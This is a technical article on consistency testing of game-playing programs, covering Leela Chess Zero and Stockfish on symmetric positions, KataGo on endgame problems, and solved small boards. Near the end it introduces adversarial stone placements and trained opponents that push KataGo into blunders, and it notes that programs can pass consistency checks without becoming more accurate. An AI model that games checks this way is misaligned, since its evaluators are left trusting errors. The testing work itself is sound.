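Husna and Müller did not establish why search helps so little, but one likely reason is the length of the solutions. A wrong move may lose a single point, and the loss becomes visible only dozens of moves later. Until then, the search relies on a value network that can't distinguish the two outcomes. The averages for good and bad moves therefore stay close, and small errors determine which move the program chooses. The solver avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to play out the regions in every possible order.

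### What 22 composed problems can show

The problems are artificial, and Müller himself asked in *Decomposition Search* whether such studies are really Go. He noted that the regions are completely independent, the territories are completely safe and there is almost no ko, whereas a real endgame overlaps with unfinished fighting. However, the local positions and their values are realistic.

White's winning margin in these problems is half a point, so a one-point mistake turns a win into a loss. In most games between a strong program and a person, the same mistake would not change the result. The composer also chose the positions for their difficulty, not as a sample of ordinary endgames. Accuracy on these problems is therefore weak evidence of how often KataGo loses games it was winning.

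People who don't know the mathematics also find these positions hard, so KataGo's errors do not mean that it plays worse than humans. Husna recounts that Berlekamp once set up an endgame, beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped sides and won again.

The experiment shows, more narrowly, that the strong network with search chose losing moves in positions whose correct answers are known exactly, although it plays far above human level in ordinary games. These errors don't depend on an opponent's tricks or on the odd-looking positions that other researchers have used to make KataGo blunder.

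The tested network belongs to an old series, which KataGo's training site introduced in March 2023. The project released a larger type of network in May 2024 and an even larger one in April 2026. In August 2026 it switched its training to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and the site's strongest network is now a transformer. Nobody seems to have published results for the newer networks on Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems. Testing them would not take much work, since Müller's *Computer Go Test Collection* (1995) includes both the original and the modified problems as game files.

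### Exact results on small boards

Researchers can also solve Go from the empty board if the board is small enough. The most recent results come from Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*. Their solver, Sanko, covers boards of up to 30 points, including 5×5 and 5×6. (A full-size board has 361.)

To establish that a board is worth 12 points to Black, the solver needs two proofs, one that Black wins with a komi of 11½ and one that White wins with a komi of 12½.

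The rule on repetition makes exact solving difficult. *Positional superko* forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so whether a move is legal depends on the entire game so far. A solver that has proved a win for Black in some position can't automatically reuse the proof when it reaches the same position by a different sequence of moves.

Kharma and Schintke worked out when a proof that Black wins can safely be reused for a position reached by a new route. The proof may fail if the new route has already passed through a position that Black must create later in the proof, because that move is now illegal. If the route has passed through a position that White would create, White has one fewer option and Black still wins. With two further conditions, this rule reduced the search by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing proofs only when the sets of earlier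 positions were identical. Sanko solved 5×5 in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best program needed 5¼ hours with six processes.

The exact answer can depend heavily on the rules. On a 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler ko rules of earlier solvers, but only 12 under positional superko. A tester who used the older solution to grade a program that plays by superko could mark correct moves as mistakes. Kharma and Schintke also published their program and the output of every run, so others can repeat the calculation. Nobody had published both for earlier solutions of empty boards.

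The solved boards have rarely been used to test KataGo. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, an informal web page, compares the program with a known line of perfect play after one particular opening on 5×5. KataGo mostly agreed with that line. Its largest disagreement came at the fourth move, where it rated two alternatives 1½ points better than the move in the solution. One line of best play after those alternatives also ended in a three-point win for Black, the same result as the published line. KataGo had overestimated the gain, but its move was probably as good. Because more than one move can be optimal, a tester needs the full set of optimal moves, as Husna and Müller had, rather than a single perfect line.

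On a 7×7 board, exact results exist only for a variant, Killall-Go, in which Black starts with two stones and must capture every white stone to win. The solver in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) proved the results of several three-move openings. It is based on an AlphaZero-style program, but its network estimates how much work a proof will take instead of who is winning. A bad estimate wastes time but can't produce a false proof. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still describes White's win in the whole game as a belief among Go experts.

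For ordinary 9×9 Go, players have to rely on KataGo's own analysis. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the opening lines rated as draws in the 2024 edition are still rated as draws in the new one, but the evaluations of some other variations changed a great deal.

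## Leela Chess Zero tested for contradictory evaluations

Consistency rules can expose errors in ordinary chess middlegames, which no tablebase covers. Fluri and colleagues had Leela evaluate pairs of positions whose correct values are equal or opposite, and checked whether its evaluations were too. In over 99% of 1.4 million comparisons, they were consistent to within 0.25 on Leela's scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). In a few hundred, the discrepancy exceeded 0.5.

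### Four rules for related positions

Leela evaluates a position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a correct evaluation changes sign after each move.

The simplest rule concerns *forced moves*. Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for instance when a king in check has a single square to go to. The maximum in the formula for game value then covers only that move $a$, which leaves

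$$V(s) = -V(s_a)$$

The evaluations before and after the move should be exact opposites.

*Board transformations* apply to positions without pawns or castling rights. A tester can rotate such a position by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflect it across the board's vertical axis, horizontal axis or either diagonal. None of these seven transformations changes the game value, because direction matters in chess only for pawn moves and castling.

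A tester can also *exchange the two sides*, even in positions with pawns or castling rights. The pieces swap colors, the board flips top to bottom so that pawns still advance in the right direction, each side takes the other's castling rights, and the other player is to move. For example, a white king on e1 and pawn on e2 with White to move become a black king on e8 and pawn on e7 with Black to move. The player to move faces the same task in both positions, so the evaluation should be the same.

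The rule on *recommended moves* holds only approximately. Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the best move it has found, so when it searches the position after that move, the new evaluation should be close to the opposite of the first.

However, the second search starts one half-move closer to the end of the game and can use its whole budget on the opponent's replies, so some change in the evaluation is normal. If Leela evaluates a position at +0.3 and wins 70 half-moves later, its evaluation has to rise by 0.7, or about 0.01 per half-move. Fluri and colleagues expect changes on the order of $1/N$ with $N$ half-moves to go and don't count such small changes as failures. This problem hardly arises with a forced move, because both searches examine practically the same lines.

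### How often the evaluations disagreed

For three of the rules, the researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board.

Such games rarely contain positions without pawns, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial pawnless positions to test the board transformations. Each side had a king and the same three other pieces. Leela evaluated every position in several orientations, and the researchers recorded the largest difference between its evaluations.

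Leela searched 400 nodes for each evaluation, which the paper considers enough for superhuman play. The settings made its output almost perfectly repeatable, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences. The table shows how often they exceeded four thresholds:

| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
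| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a difference of 0.5 means that Leela's two forecasts differ by a quarter of a point per game. At least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more on Leela's scale, since the larger error is at least half the difference.

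Board transformations gave Leela more chances to fail than the other rules did, because the researchers compared several orientations of a position instead of two positions. Leela's training may also have contributed to the failures. Haque and colleagues note that AlphaZero, unlike its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, did not use rotations and reflections in training, because a rotated or reflected chess position is generally not equivalent to the original. A network trained this way has to learn separately how a queen works in each corner of the board, and its training probably includes few positions with eight pieces and no pawns.

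The figures for exchanging the sides are probably low because of how Leela's input is encoded. AlphaZero's input shows the board from the side of the player to move, and Leela's design follows AlphaZero's. The network therefore receives almost identical input for a position and its exchanged version, so Leela's good result on this rule is weak evidence that it understands the positions.

### A rook move that allows mate

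One failure comes from a master game. Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate dropped to 0%, because the move gives White an opportunity to checkmate.

These percentages can be converted back to Leela's usual scale. Leela calculates the probability of a win from its evaluation $q$ and its estimate $d$ of the probability of a draw:

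$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d)$$

With $p = 0.68$, the evaluation $q$ was between 0.36 (if Leela assigned zero probability to a draw) and 0.68 (if it assigned zero probability to a loss). If Leela assigned a probability of 1 to White's mate after the rook move, its evaluation for Black was −1, and the two evaluations were at least 1.36 apart.

Search probably explains much of the difference. Before Black moved, Leela had to divide 400 nodes among all of Black's possible moves, so it may have visited White's mating reply rarely or never. After the move, it could use all 400 on White's replies.

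Here a person can tell which evaluation was wrong by checking the mate on a board. The 68% was the error.

Fluri and colleagues call the rook move a blunder. Under the definition used here, it was a mistake only if Black had a move that didn't lose. Leela calculated the 68% for the rook move itself, so the figure isn't evidence that Black had such a move.

In other examples from the paper, rotating the board or exchanging the sides changed the winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points.

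### More search reduces contradictions slowly

The researchers repeated the test on recommended moves with different search budgets:

| Nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

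Increasing Leela's search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, made failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. The decline is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each doubling of the search removes roughly the same share of the failures, about 30% for differences over 0.05 and 47% for differences over 0.25. At that rate, Leela would need almost 80 times as much search to remove 90% of the differences over 0.05.

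These budgets are all small. On the hardware of the 2021 tournament final, Leela would search 3,200 nodes in about a fortieth of a second. If the trend continued to a full second of search, slightly under 1% of recommended moves would still change the evaluation by more than 0.05, and about one in 100,000 by more than 0.25. This is an extrapolation, since Fluri and colleagues tested no more than 3,200 nodes.

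More search helped less with rotated and reflected boards than with recommended moves. Searching four times as many nodes reduced the share of evaluation differences over 0.25 from 0.6% to 0.4% for rotated and reflected boards, and from 0.2% to 0.06% for recommended moves.

### Searching for contradictions on purpose

Random sampling becomes less useful as errors get rarer. If one position in ten million produces a particular contradiction, a tester will need to try about ten million random positions to find an example.

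Finding no failures is also weak evidence that a program is consistent. After 400,000 positions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 130,000, at the 95% confidence level. Each position needs at least two searches, and the chess experiments already took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics card.

Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random positions and gradually changes them to make the contradictions larger:

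1. Generate 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Have Leela evaluate each one before and after a rotation by 180 degrees. The difference is the position's score.
3. Select high-scoring positions and put them in pairs.
4. Exchange some pieces between the two boards in each pair.
5. Make a small random change to every board, such as moving one piece, replacing a piece with another kind for both players, or changing whose turn it is.
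6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 20 generations. Then start again with new random positions, until the total reaches 50,000.

The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations and no access to the network's inner workings. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, random sampling and three runs of the guided search gave these results:

| Difference | Random | Guided, run 1 | Guided, run 2 | Guided, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
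| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Over 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The paper reports that the guided search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. That figure matches the first run, where the guided search found about 45 positions with differences over 0.75 and random sampling found about five. The exact ratio is unreliable with so few positions, but the guided search found several times as many large contradictions in all three runs. In the second run, it also found a difference of more than 1, which random sampling never did.

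Random sampling found more differences between 0.05 and 0.1 than the guided search did, possibly because the guided search looked only at rotations by 180 degrees. If the researchers compared the random positions in all orientations, as in their main experiment, those positions had more chances to exceed a low threshold. In that case the table also understates the advantage of the guided search.

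There may be fewer different weaknesses than failures, because the algorithm creates new positions by slightly changing old ones, and many failures may be near-copies of each other. One of the permitted changes rotates the board by 180 degrees, which produces the same pair of positions in reverse order. Fluri and colleagues don't report how many failures were distinct.

The guided results also don't measure how often Leela goes wrong, because the algorithm selects positions for their contradictions. A tester who needs an error rate still has to sample at random. Guided search is meant to find examples that random sampling would miss, and Fluri and colleagues expect that it may become the only way to find any contradictions in stronger programs. They leave open whether it can find the important ones efficiently.

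### Stockfish under the same rules

The researchers ran the same tests on Stockfish 15.1, which had to search about 81,000 nodes to match Leela's strength at 400 nodes. Stockfish also broke all four rules, but in a different pattern. Exchanging the sides changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, compared with 0.4% for Leela. With rotated and reflected boards, the figures were 7.5% for Stockfish and 20.2% for Leela.

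These percentages do not compare the two programs fairly. On the converted scale, Stockfish reaches +1 as soon as it estimates that a win is sufficiently likely, whereas Leela gives +1 only when it has found a forced mate, so the conversion exaggerates the differences between Stockfish's evaluations.

Two versions of Stockfish can be compared more safely. Stockfish 15.1 could still run with its older evaluation function, handwritten by chess experts. With that function, it needed about 4.1 million nodes to play as well as Leela, and exchanging the sides then changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 16.4% of positions. With 81,000 nodes, it was much weaker than the neural network version, but its rate of 25.8% was almost the same as that version's.

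The comparison shows that a program's rate of contradictions is a poor measure of how well it plays, because two versions of equal strength had different rates and two of very different strength had nearly equal ones. Fluri and colleagues also see slight evidence here that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation function does.

### Errors that cause no contradiction

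A program that evaluated every position at 0 would pass all four tests, and less extreme programs can make errors that the tests miss too. Take $k$ equivalent positions whose correct evaluation is $y$, and call the program's evaluations $E_1,\dots,E_k$. Each error can be split into two parts,

$$E_i - y = b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the average error over all $k$ positions and the $e_i$ add up to zero. A consistency test compares evaluations with each other, and

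$$E_i - E_j = e_i - e_j$$

The shared error $b$ has dropped out. It can be as large as the scale allows without affecting the result of the test.

Suppose the correct evaluation of a position and its mirror image is 0, but a program gives them +0.5 and +0.7. The difference of 0.2 proves that at least one evaluation is off by at least 0.1, though the actual errors are 0.5 and 0.7.

The developers could now make the program evaluate both positions and report the average. It would give +0.6 each time, and the contradiction would be gone, but the evaluation would still be off by 0.6. Averaging does help a little, because the mean squared error is

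$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(E_i-y)^2 = b^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} e_i^2$$

and averaging removes the second term. In the example, the mean squared error falls from 0.37 to 0.36.

Developers could remove the contradictions even more easily by having the program turn every position to a standard orientation before evaluating it. Equivalent positions would then all get the same evaluation, but the evaluations would be no more accurate on average. A tester therefore needs to know how a program handles symmetry before treating the absence of contradictions as a good sign. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a future model completely just because it passes simple checks.

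In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six large language models to evaluate chess positions in centipawns and measured both kinds of error. All six models failed badly on rotated boards, which were excluded from the comparison. On the other tests, the more consistent models were generally also closer to Stockfish, and the rankings by consistency and by closeness to Stockfish differed only in the order of the top two models.

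Consistent evaluations can still be inaccurate. When the researchers reflected positions from left to right, Kimi K2 Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the smallest average difference between its two evaluations, at 95 centipawns. The differences for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about twice as large. But Kimi's evaluations of the original positions differed from Stockfish's by an average of 396 centipawns, compared with 359 for GPT-5.1 and 337 for Claude.

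The comparison is weak because Kimi left about a fifth of the pairs unanswered and Stockfish's evaluations, which come from a fairly shallow search, are only estimates. To measure how many errors a consistency test misses, a researcher would need positions with known values.

### An experiment on solved positions

Endgame tablebases provide positions with known results. The 200,000 artificial positions that Leela evaluated had eight pieces and no pawns. The complete tablebases stop at seven pieces, and Lichess's Op1 covers only positions with pawns. With one piece fewer on each side, a tester could have looked up every answer.

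The experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose positions without pawns from a tablebase, keeping only those in which some legal move is a mistake.
2. Have the program evaluate each position and choose a move in all eight orientations.
3. Look up each move to see whether it keeps the game value.
4. Sort the positions by whether the program made a mistake in any orientation and whether its evaluations contradicted each other by more than a chosen threshold.

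Among the positions with a mistake, the share that also had a contradiction would measure how many real errors the consistency test detects. Leela might also contradict itself without making a mistake, for example by evaluating a won position at +0.9 in one orientation and +0.4 in another but playing a winning move in both.

How many mistakes this comparison exposes depends on what causes them. If the orientation of the board caused them more or less at random, a program with a low error rate would almost never repeat a mistake in all eight versions, so comparing the versions would expose nearly every one. If they came from a flaw in how the program evaluates the position itself, it would make them in every orientation, and the comparison would miss them.

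The strong Leela network from 2021 made 7,338 mistakes without search in the three pawnless endings with two pieces each, which would be plenty for such a study. With 1,600 simulations it made only seven, so a test of the full program would need larger endings. Haque and colleagues needed 30 days to run queen against queen at four settings, with each position in a single orientation, so the test would have to use a sample of positions.

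In 2021, Haque and colleagues proposed checking whether Leela's decisions are consistent across symmetric endgame positions. They could not do this with their own data because they had kept only one position from each set of equivalent ones. Sadmine and colleagues also kept only one position from each set in their 2023 study. None of the follow-up studies that Haque and colleagues listed in their 2024 talk compares symmetric positions.

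In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues left seven-piece endgames out of one of their consistency tests on Stockfish because tablebases already solve them. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines consistency tests with tablebases for a strong chess program.

The most similar test uses tic-tac-toe, a far simpler game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play it and compared their moves with perfect play. They also checked whether their best model chose corresponding moves on rotated and reflected boards, which it did only about 57% of the time. When each board in a pair had a single best move, the figure was about 60%, so at least one move was wrong in the other 40% or so of these pairs.

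By a rough estimate, the comparison exposed at least 70% of the pairs in which the model chose a wrong move. In a separate sample of 100 boards with a single best move, the model found that move 72 times. If it did equally well on the symmetric pairs, it chose 56 wrong moves per 100 pairs (200 boards), so at most 56 pairs contained an error. Contradictions exposed 40 of those pairs.

Leela's share could be very different. The language model made mistakes on more than a quarter of the boards, while Leela with search makes them in far fewer than one in a thousand endgame positions. The few mistakes that remain after so much training and search may well be ones it repeats in every orientation.

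## Stockfish on mirrored positions: an error or an effect of shallow search?

Stockfish sometimes gives equivalent positions very different evaluations. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2023), Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues took these differences as signs of faults in the program. Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves, and concluded that there was no bug. The two findings are compatible, because a program can give a wrong answer without containing a programming error.

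### The original test

Méndez and colleagues ran Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, including random positions, endgames, checkmate problems and positions from real games. Stockfish searches in rounds, first to depth 1, then to depth 2 and so on. They stopped it at depth 10, or ten half-moves, although Stockfish follows some lines further and cuts others short.

Three of their rules resemble those tested on Leela: reflections (including left-right reflections of boards with pawns), the exchange of the two sides, and recommended moves. Stockfish's evaluations here are from White's point of view, not the point of view of the player to move, so exchanging the sides should change only the sign. The researchers also tested a *better-piece* rule, under which replacing a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, should not make the evaluation worse for its owner.

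Stockfish broke each rule in some positions. When Martin and colleagues reran the original code, they got nearly the same results, with very few violations of the better-piece rule. Random variation can't explain the differences, since Stockfish gives the same output every time it runs on a single processor thread.

### When a difference counts as a violation

Two searches rarely agree to the centipawn, so the original study allowed for some deviation. For evaluations $x$ and $y$, both converted to the same player's side, a pair is a violation only if

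$$|x-y| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} > \delta$$

The second condition excludes disagreements about the size of a winning advantage. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns differ by 100, a relative difference of only 100/2,100, or about 0.05. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by 100, but their relative difference is 0.5. If the two evaluations favor different players, the relative difference is always 1, so only the first condition matters.

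The share of violations depends heavily on these thresholds. Martin and colleagues tested the exchange of sides with Stockfish 15 at depth 10 on the original positions. At the tightest setting, with ε at 10 centipawns and δ at 0.05, 30.93% of the pairs were violations. This setting would count a pair such as +0.20 and +0.31, a difference hardly any player would care about. At the loosest setting, with ε at 100 and δ at 0.5, the share was 10.48%. A pair counts at that setting only if its evaluations are more than a pawn apart and either favor different players or differ by more than a factor of three.

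A position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games meets even that standard. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 evaluated it at +0.66. After the exchange of sides, the evaluation should have been −0.66, because the player with the advantage was now Black, but it was −2.17. The gap is 151 centipawns, and the relative difference is 151/283, or about 0.53.

When evaluations are close to a threshold, tiny changes in them can alter the number of violations counted. In the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match, the original study found four violations at the medium setting (25 centipawns and 0.25). Martin and colleagues found only one, although their evaluations were almost the same as the original study's.

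No single threshold suits every position either. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters. One said a difference of 0.3 pawns can matter in a quiet position, and another said even a loss of five pawns can be acceptable in a chaotic one.

### Deeper searches and positions from real games

All four players considered depth 10 too shallow for any purpose. Some go to depth 25 or 30, and one said chess.com's analysis uses depth 18.

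Martin and colleagues expected violations to become rarer at greater depth, but on the original positions they didn't. At depths 15 and 20, violations of the exchange rule rose by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds, and violations of the recommended-move rule rose by 5.9. For reflections, violations fell by less than two points.

The kind of position mattered more. About 600 of the original positions came from real games. At depth 10, these gave more small discrepancies than the full set but far fewer large ones (about 1% instead of 10% at the loosest thresholds). Searching to depth 20 then lowered the average for the exchange rule by 7.7 points.

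The researchers also tested 21,000 positions from Lichess games, with players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. For left-right reflections at depth 20, the violation rate averaged 3.4% across the thresholds tested for ε, and there were almost no violations when ε was above 30 centipawns.

Stockfish 16 broke the rules slightly less often than Stockfish 15. On the original positions at depth 10, the average rate fell by 3.7 points for the exchange of sides and by 0.9 for left-right reflection. Part of this drop may only reflect a change of units. According to the Stockfish 15.1 announcement, the new scale, which is tied to the chance of winning, makes evaluations somewhat smaller. The same disagreement is then fewer centipawns and less likely to exceed a fixed ε.

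### How the order of moves changes an evaluation

When Stockfish starts searching a position, it has to put the legal moves in order before it has evaluated them. That order depends partly on where the pieces stand, so Stockfish doesn't examine the moves on a reflected board in the corresponding order.

In a complete alpha-beta search to a fixed depth, move order would affect the time needed but not the result. But Stockfish searches some moves less deeply than others, and a move's place in the order influences how deeply it is searched. Years before either study, the user bob gave this explanation in *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, a forum thread that tissatussa had started after noticing the effect.

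Suppose two quiet moves, A and B, look equally good, but B wins a rook on the ninth half-move. If Stockfish considers A first, it might search A to depth 10 and B only to depth 8, and miss the win. On the mirrored board it considers B first, searches it to the full depth and finds the win. The two evaluations then differ by several pawns. In the next iteration, even the shortened search of B reaches the ninth half-move, and the evaluations agree again.

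Real discrepancies similarly appear and disappear as the search deepens. At the medium thresholds, the two evaluations of the Carlsen position agree at every depth from 12 to 19, disagree at depths 20, 22 and 24, and agree again from 25 to 30. A tester who compared them only at depth 19 or 21 would have found nothing wrong.

To test the explanation, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code so that it listed the moves of a position and of its transformed version in corresponding order. They counted a difference as explained only if it then disappeared completely. The table gives their results for the exchange of sides, with differences in pawns before the change:

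| Positions | Depth | Mean difference | Median difference | Explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 3.66 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 64.5% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

At depth 10, this is strong evidence that move order is the main cause. It also suggests that Stockfish's neural network usually evaluates the two versions equally, because otherwise small differences would have remained.

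The evidence is much weaker at depth 20. Martin and colleagues point out that about half of the differences count as explained if a remainder of up to 0.4 pawns is acceptable. But this standard is easy to meet, because half of the Lichess positions differed by no more than 0.06 pawns before anybody changed the code.

The high means come from a few positions in which Stockfish found a checkmate in one version but not the other. These made up more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones. Using corresponding move orders brought the two evaluations within 0.4 pawns of each other in about 45% of these random positions and 60% of these Lichess positions. The researchers could not explain the rest.

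### A fault in the code and an error in the answer

Martin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are "not a bug, but a feature" of how chess programs search. Stockfish's developers could make the move order symmetrical, but the extra computation would slow the program, and the researchers see no reason to expect better play.

That is a good argument that the code works as its developers intended, but it doesn't make the evaluations right. The rule that Fluri and colleagues applied to Leela applies here too. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, whatever caused the contradiction. In the Carlsen position, the two evaluations differ by 1.51 pawns, so at least one of them is off by about 0.75 pawns or more.

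An error of that size can change the forecast. In July 2022, an evaluation of about 1.67 corresponded to a 50% chance of winning. If Stockfish 15, released that April, used a similar scale, +0.66 means White probably won't win, while +2.17 means White probably will.

Martin and colleagues warn that a test at depth 10 may produce "false violations". These are false alarms for a developer looking for bugs, but real errors for someone who relies on the evaluation, even if many are too small to matter. The researchers reply that a chess program should be judged by its evaluation at the end of the search, not at every depth. This is fair to Stockfish, but someone who stops the search at depth 20 has only the depth-20 evaluation to use.

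When Stockfish reports a forced mate in only one of the two versions, a tester can check the mate on a board, as with Leela's rook move. But missing the mate isn't necessarily a mistake, since Stockfish may still play a winning move.

A chess search produces an estimate, and two estimates can disagree even when the code works as intended. For many other programs, such as one that computes sines, the difference between a fault in the code and an error in the answer hardly matters, so Chen, one of the inventors of metamorphic testing, presents the method as a way to find out that a program is buggy.

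Chess programmers can look for bugs more directly by leaving out the search. They have the program evaluate a position without looking ahead, then evaluate it again with the two sides exchanged. Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* explains that without a bug the two scores should be equal from the point of view of the player to move, whereas a search can turn a tiny initial difference into an enormous one. In the thread that tissatussa started, another user ran this test on Stockfish 8 and got 0.70 pawns for the player to move in both positions, so the discrepancy had come from the search.

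The same thread describes a real bug in the chess program Komodo. One part of its evaluation checked whether a rook or queen was attacking along a file through a pawn. If a queen, a bishop and a rook stood in line behind the pawn, Komodo checked only one of the two major pieces. It counted the attack if it checked the queen, but not if it checked the rook, because the bishop was in the way. Flipping the board changed which piece it checked. The developer who found the bug fixed it, but said such fixes rarely add much playing strength.

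Programmers disagree about how useful the check is. In another forum thread, *Position flipping*, asanjuan reported finding three bugs by flipping 17,000 positions. A Stockfish developer, mcostalba, had found no use for the function in years and planned to remove it. michiguel answered that his program ran the check at every evaluation in debugging mode, which had caught bugs very early.

### Rules that correct answers can break

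The test assumes that left-right reflection preserves a position's game value, which may not hold when either side can still castle. Reflection moves a white king from e1 to d1 and a rook from h1 to a1, where the rules don't allow castling. For this reason, michiguel reflected the board only when castling was no longer possible.

Exchanging the sides can also invalidate castling rights. Flipping the board from top to bottom preserves them, but rotating it by 180 degrees moves a king from e1 to d8. Martin and colleagues describe the transformation as a rotation, and they used only Lichess positions without castling in the move-order experiment.

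The original set of positions also contained some illegal ones, such as those with both kings in check. Stockfish may crash on these or return a meaningless evaluation. Martin and colleagues wrote a filter to remove them.

The better-piece rule is false even in ordinary legal positions. Martin and colleagues justify it by noting that a queen has more moves than a rook or bishop. But a queen can also leave the opponent with no legal move, which is stalemate and a draw if the opponent isn't in check.

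Put White's king on c2 and a white rook on c8, with Black's king on a1, a black rook on d4 and Black to move. White wins:

- If Black gives check with the rook on c4, White's rook captures it. Black's king has only one move, to a2, and White mates with the rook on a4.
- White also threatens to give check on a8 and mate. Black can prevent this by moving the rook to a4, but White's king then goes to b3, where it attacks the rook and prepares mate on c1. Black can't meet both threats.

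Replacing the white rook with a queen, a stronger piece, turns the win into a draw. Black gives the same check on c4. If White's king moves away, Black's rook takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, it also controls a2, and Black is stalemated.

This is the end of a famous endgame study. In 1895 Fernando Saavedra, a Spanish priest living in Glasgow, discovered that White must promote a pawn on c8 to a rook rather than a queen.

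A program that evaluated both positions correctly would break the better-piece rule, so the test is unsound. It could still help find positions worth checking. Fluri and colleagues suggest allowing unsound tests if errors become very rare, provided that a person or a trustworthy program reviews what the tests flag. Here a four-piece tablebase would give the correct result for both positions.

### Whether the contradictions disappear

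Martin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They checked this on 200 realistic positions, searching each for up to 15 minutes. Even if none of the 200 was an exception, up to 1.5% of such positions could be, at the 95% confidence level. Violations may also return after a search has become stable, as they did in the Carlsen position after eight depths in a row without one.

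Leela's contradictions declined slowly with more search, and Fluri and colleagues' figures for Stockfish 15.1 show a slow decline too. With its older, handwritten evaluation function, exchanging the sides of middlegame positions from master games gave these discrepancies, on the scale from −1 to +1:

| Positions searched | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 | 14.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
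| 4.1 million | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

About fifty times as much search removed roughly two thirds of the differences over 0.25.

A slow decline could still look like a complete disappearance in a sample of 200. At the speed Stockfish reached on Plaskett's puzzle, it would search about 1.2 billion positions in 15 minutes. If the trend in the table continued that far, about 0.3% of positions would still show a difference over 0.25, and a sample of 200 would probably contain one at most. But about 3% would show a difference over 0.1, or about six in the sample. Two measurements are too few to tell whether these smaller differences fade faster than the trend suggests or fell within Martin and colleagues' thresholds.

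The results for Leela are even harder to compare, because they come mainly from recommended moves, where some change is normal, and from very short searches.

Leela and Stockfish also evaluate equivalent boards inconsistently for different reasons. Leela's policy network, which guides the search, can give different probabilities for a board and its rotated version. Its value network can also evaluate the two boards differently, and Leela averages these evaluations over many positions, so the errors fade gradually at best. Stockfish's discrepancies come largely from the arbitrary order in which it first searches moves, which matters less once earlier rounds have shown which moves are good. Stockfish also uses the best evaluation it finds instead of an average, so a newly discovered line can change the result immediately.

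Both studies used versions of Stockfish that are several years old. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the program now corrects its evaluations using patterns from earlier in the same search. The order of moves could therefore influence the result in another way.

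## KataGo mistakes that an amateur can recognise

Some Go positions are so simple that a weak player knows the right move. If a superhuman program gets one wrong, the player can recognise the mistake without a solver. Such mistakes are hard to find because strong programs get nearly all of these positions right.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two useless stones to positions from real games and found KataGo mistakes that an amateur can recognise. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that steer KataGo into such mistakes during a game.

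### Stones that should change nothing

A stone placed deep inside settled territory usually achieves nothing, so the opponent can ignore it. If Black had a winning move before the stone appeared, the same move should still win.

To apply this idea automatically, Lan and colleagues used a strong program as an *examiner*, namely KataGo with 800 simulations per position. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the chance, from 0 to 1, that the player to move wins. A stone $b$ is *meaningless* if playing it makes about as much difference as passing:

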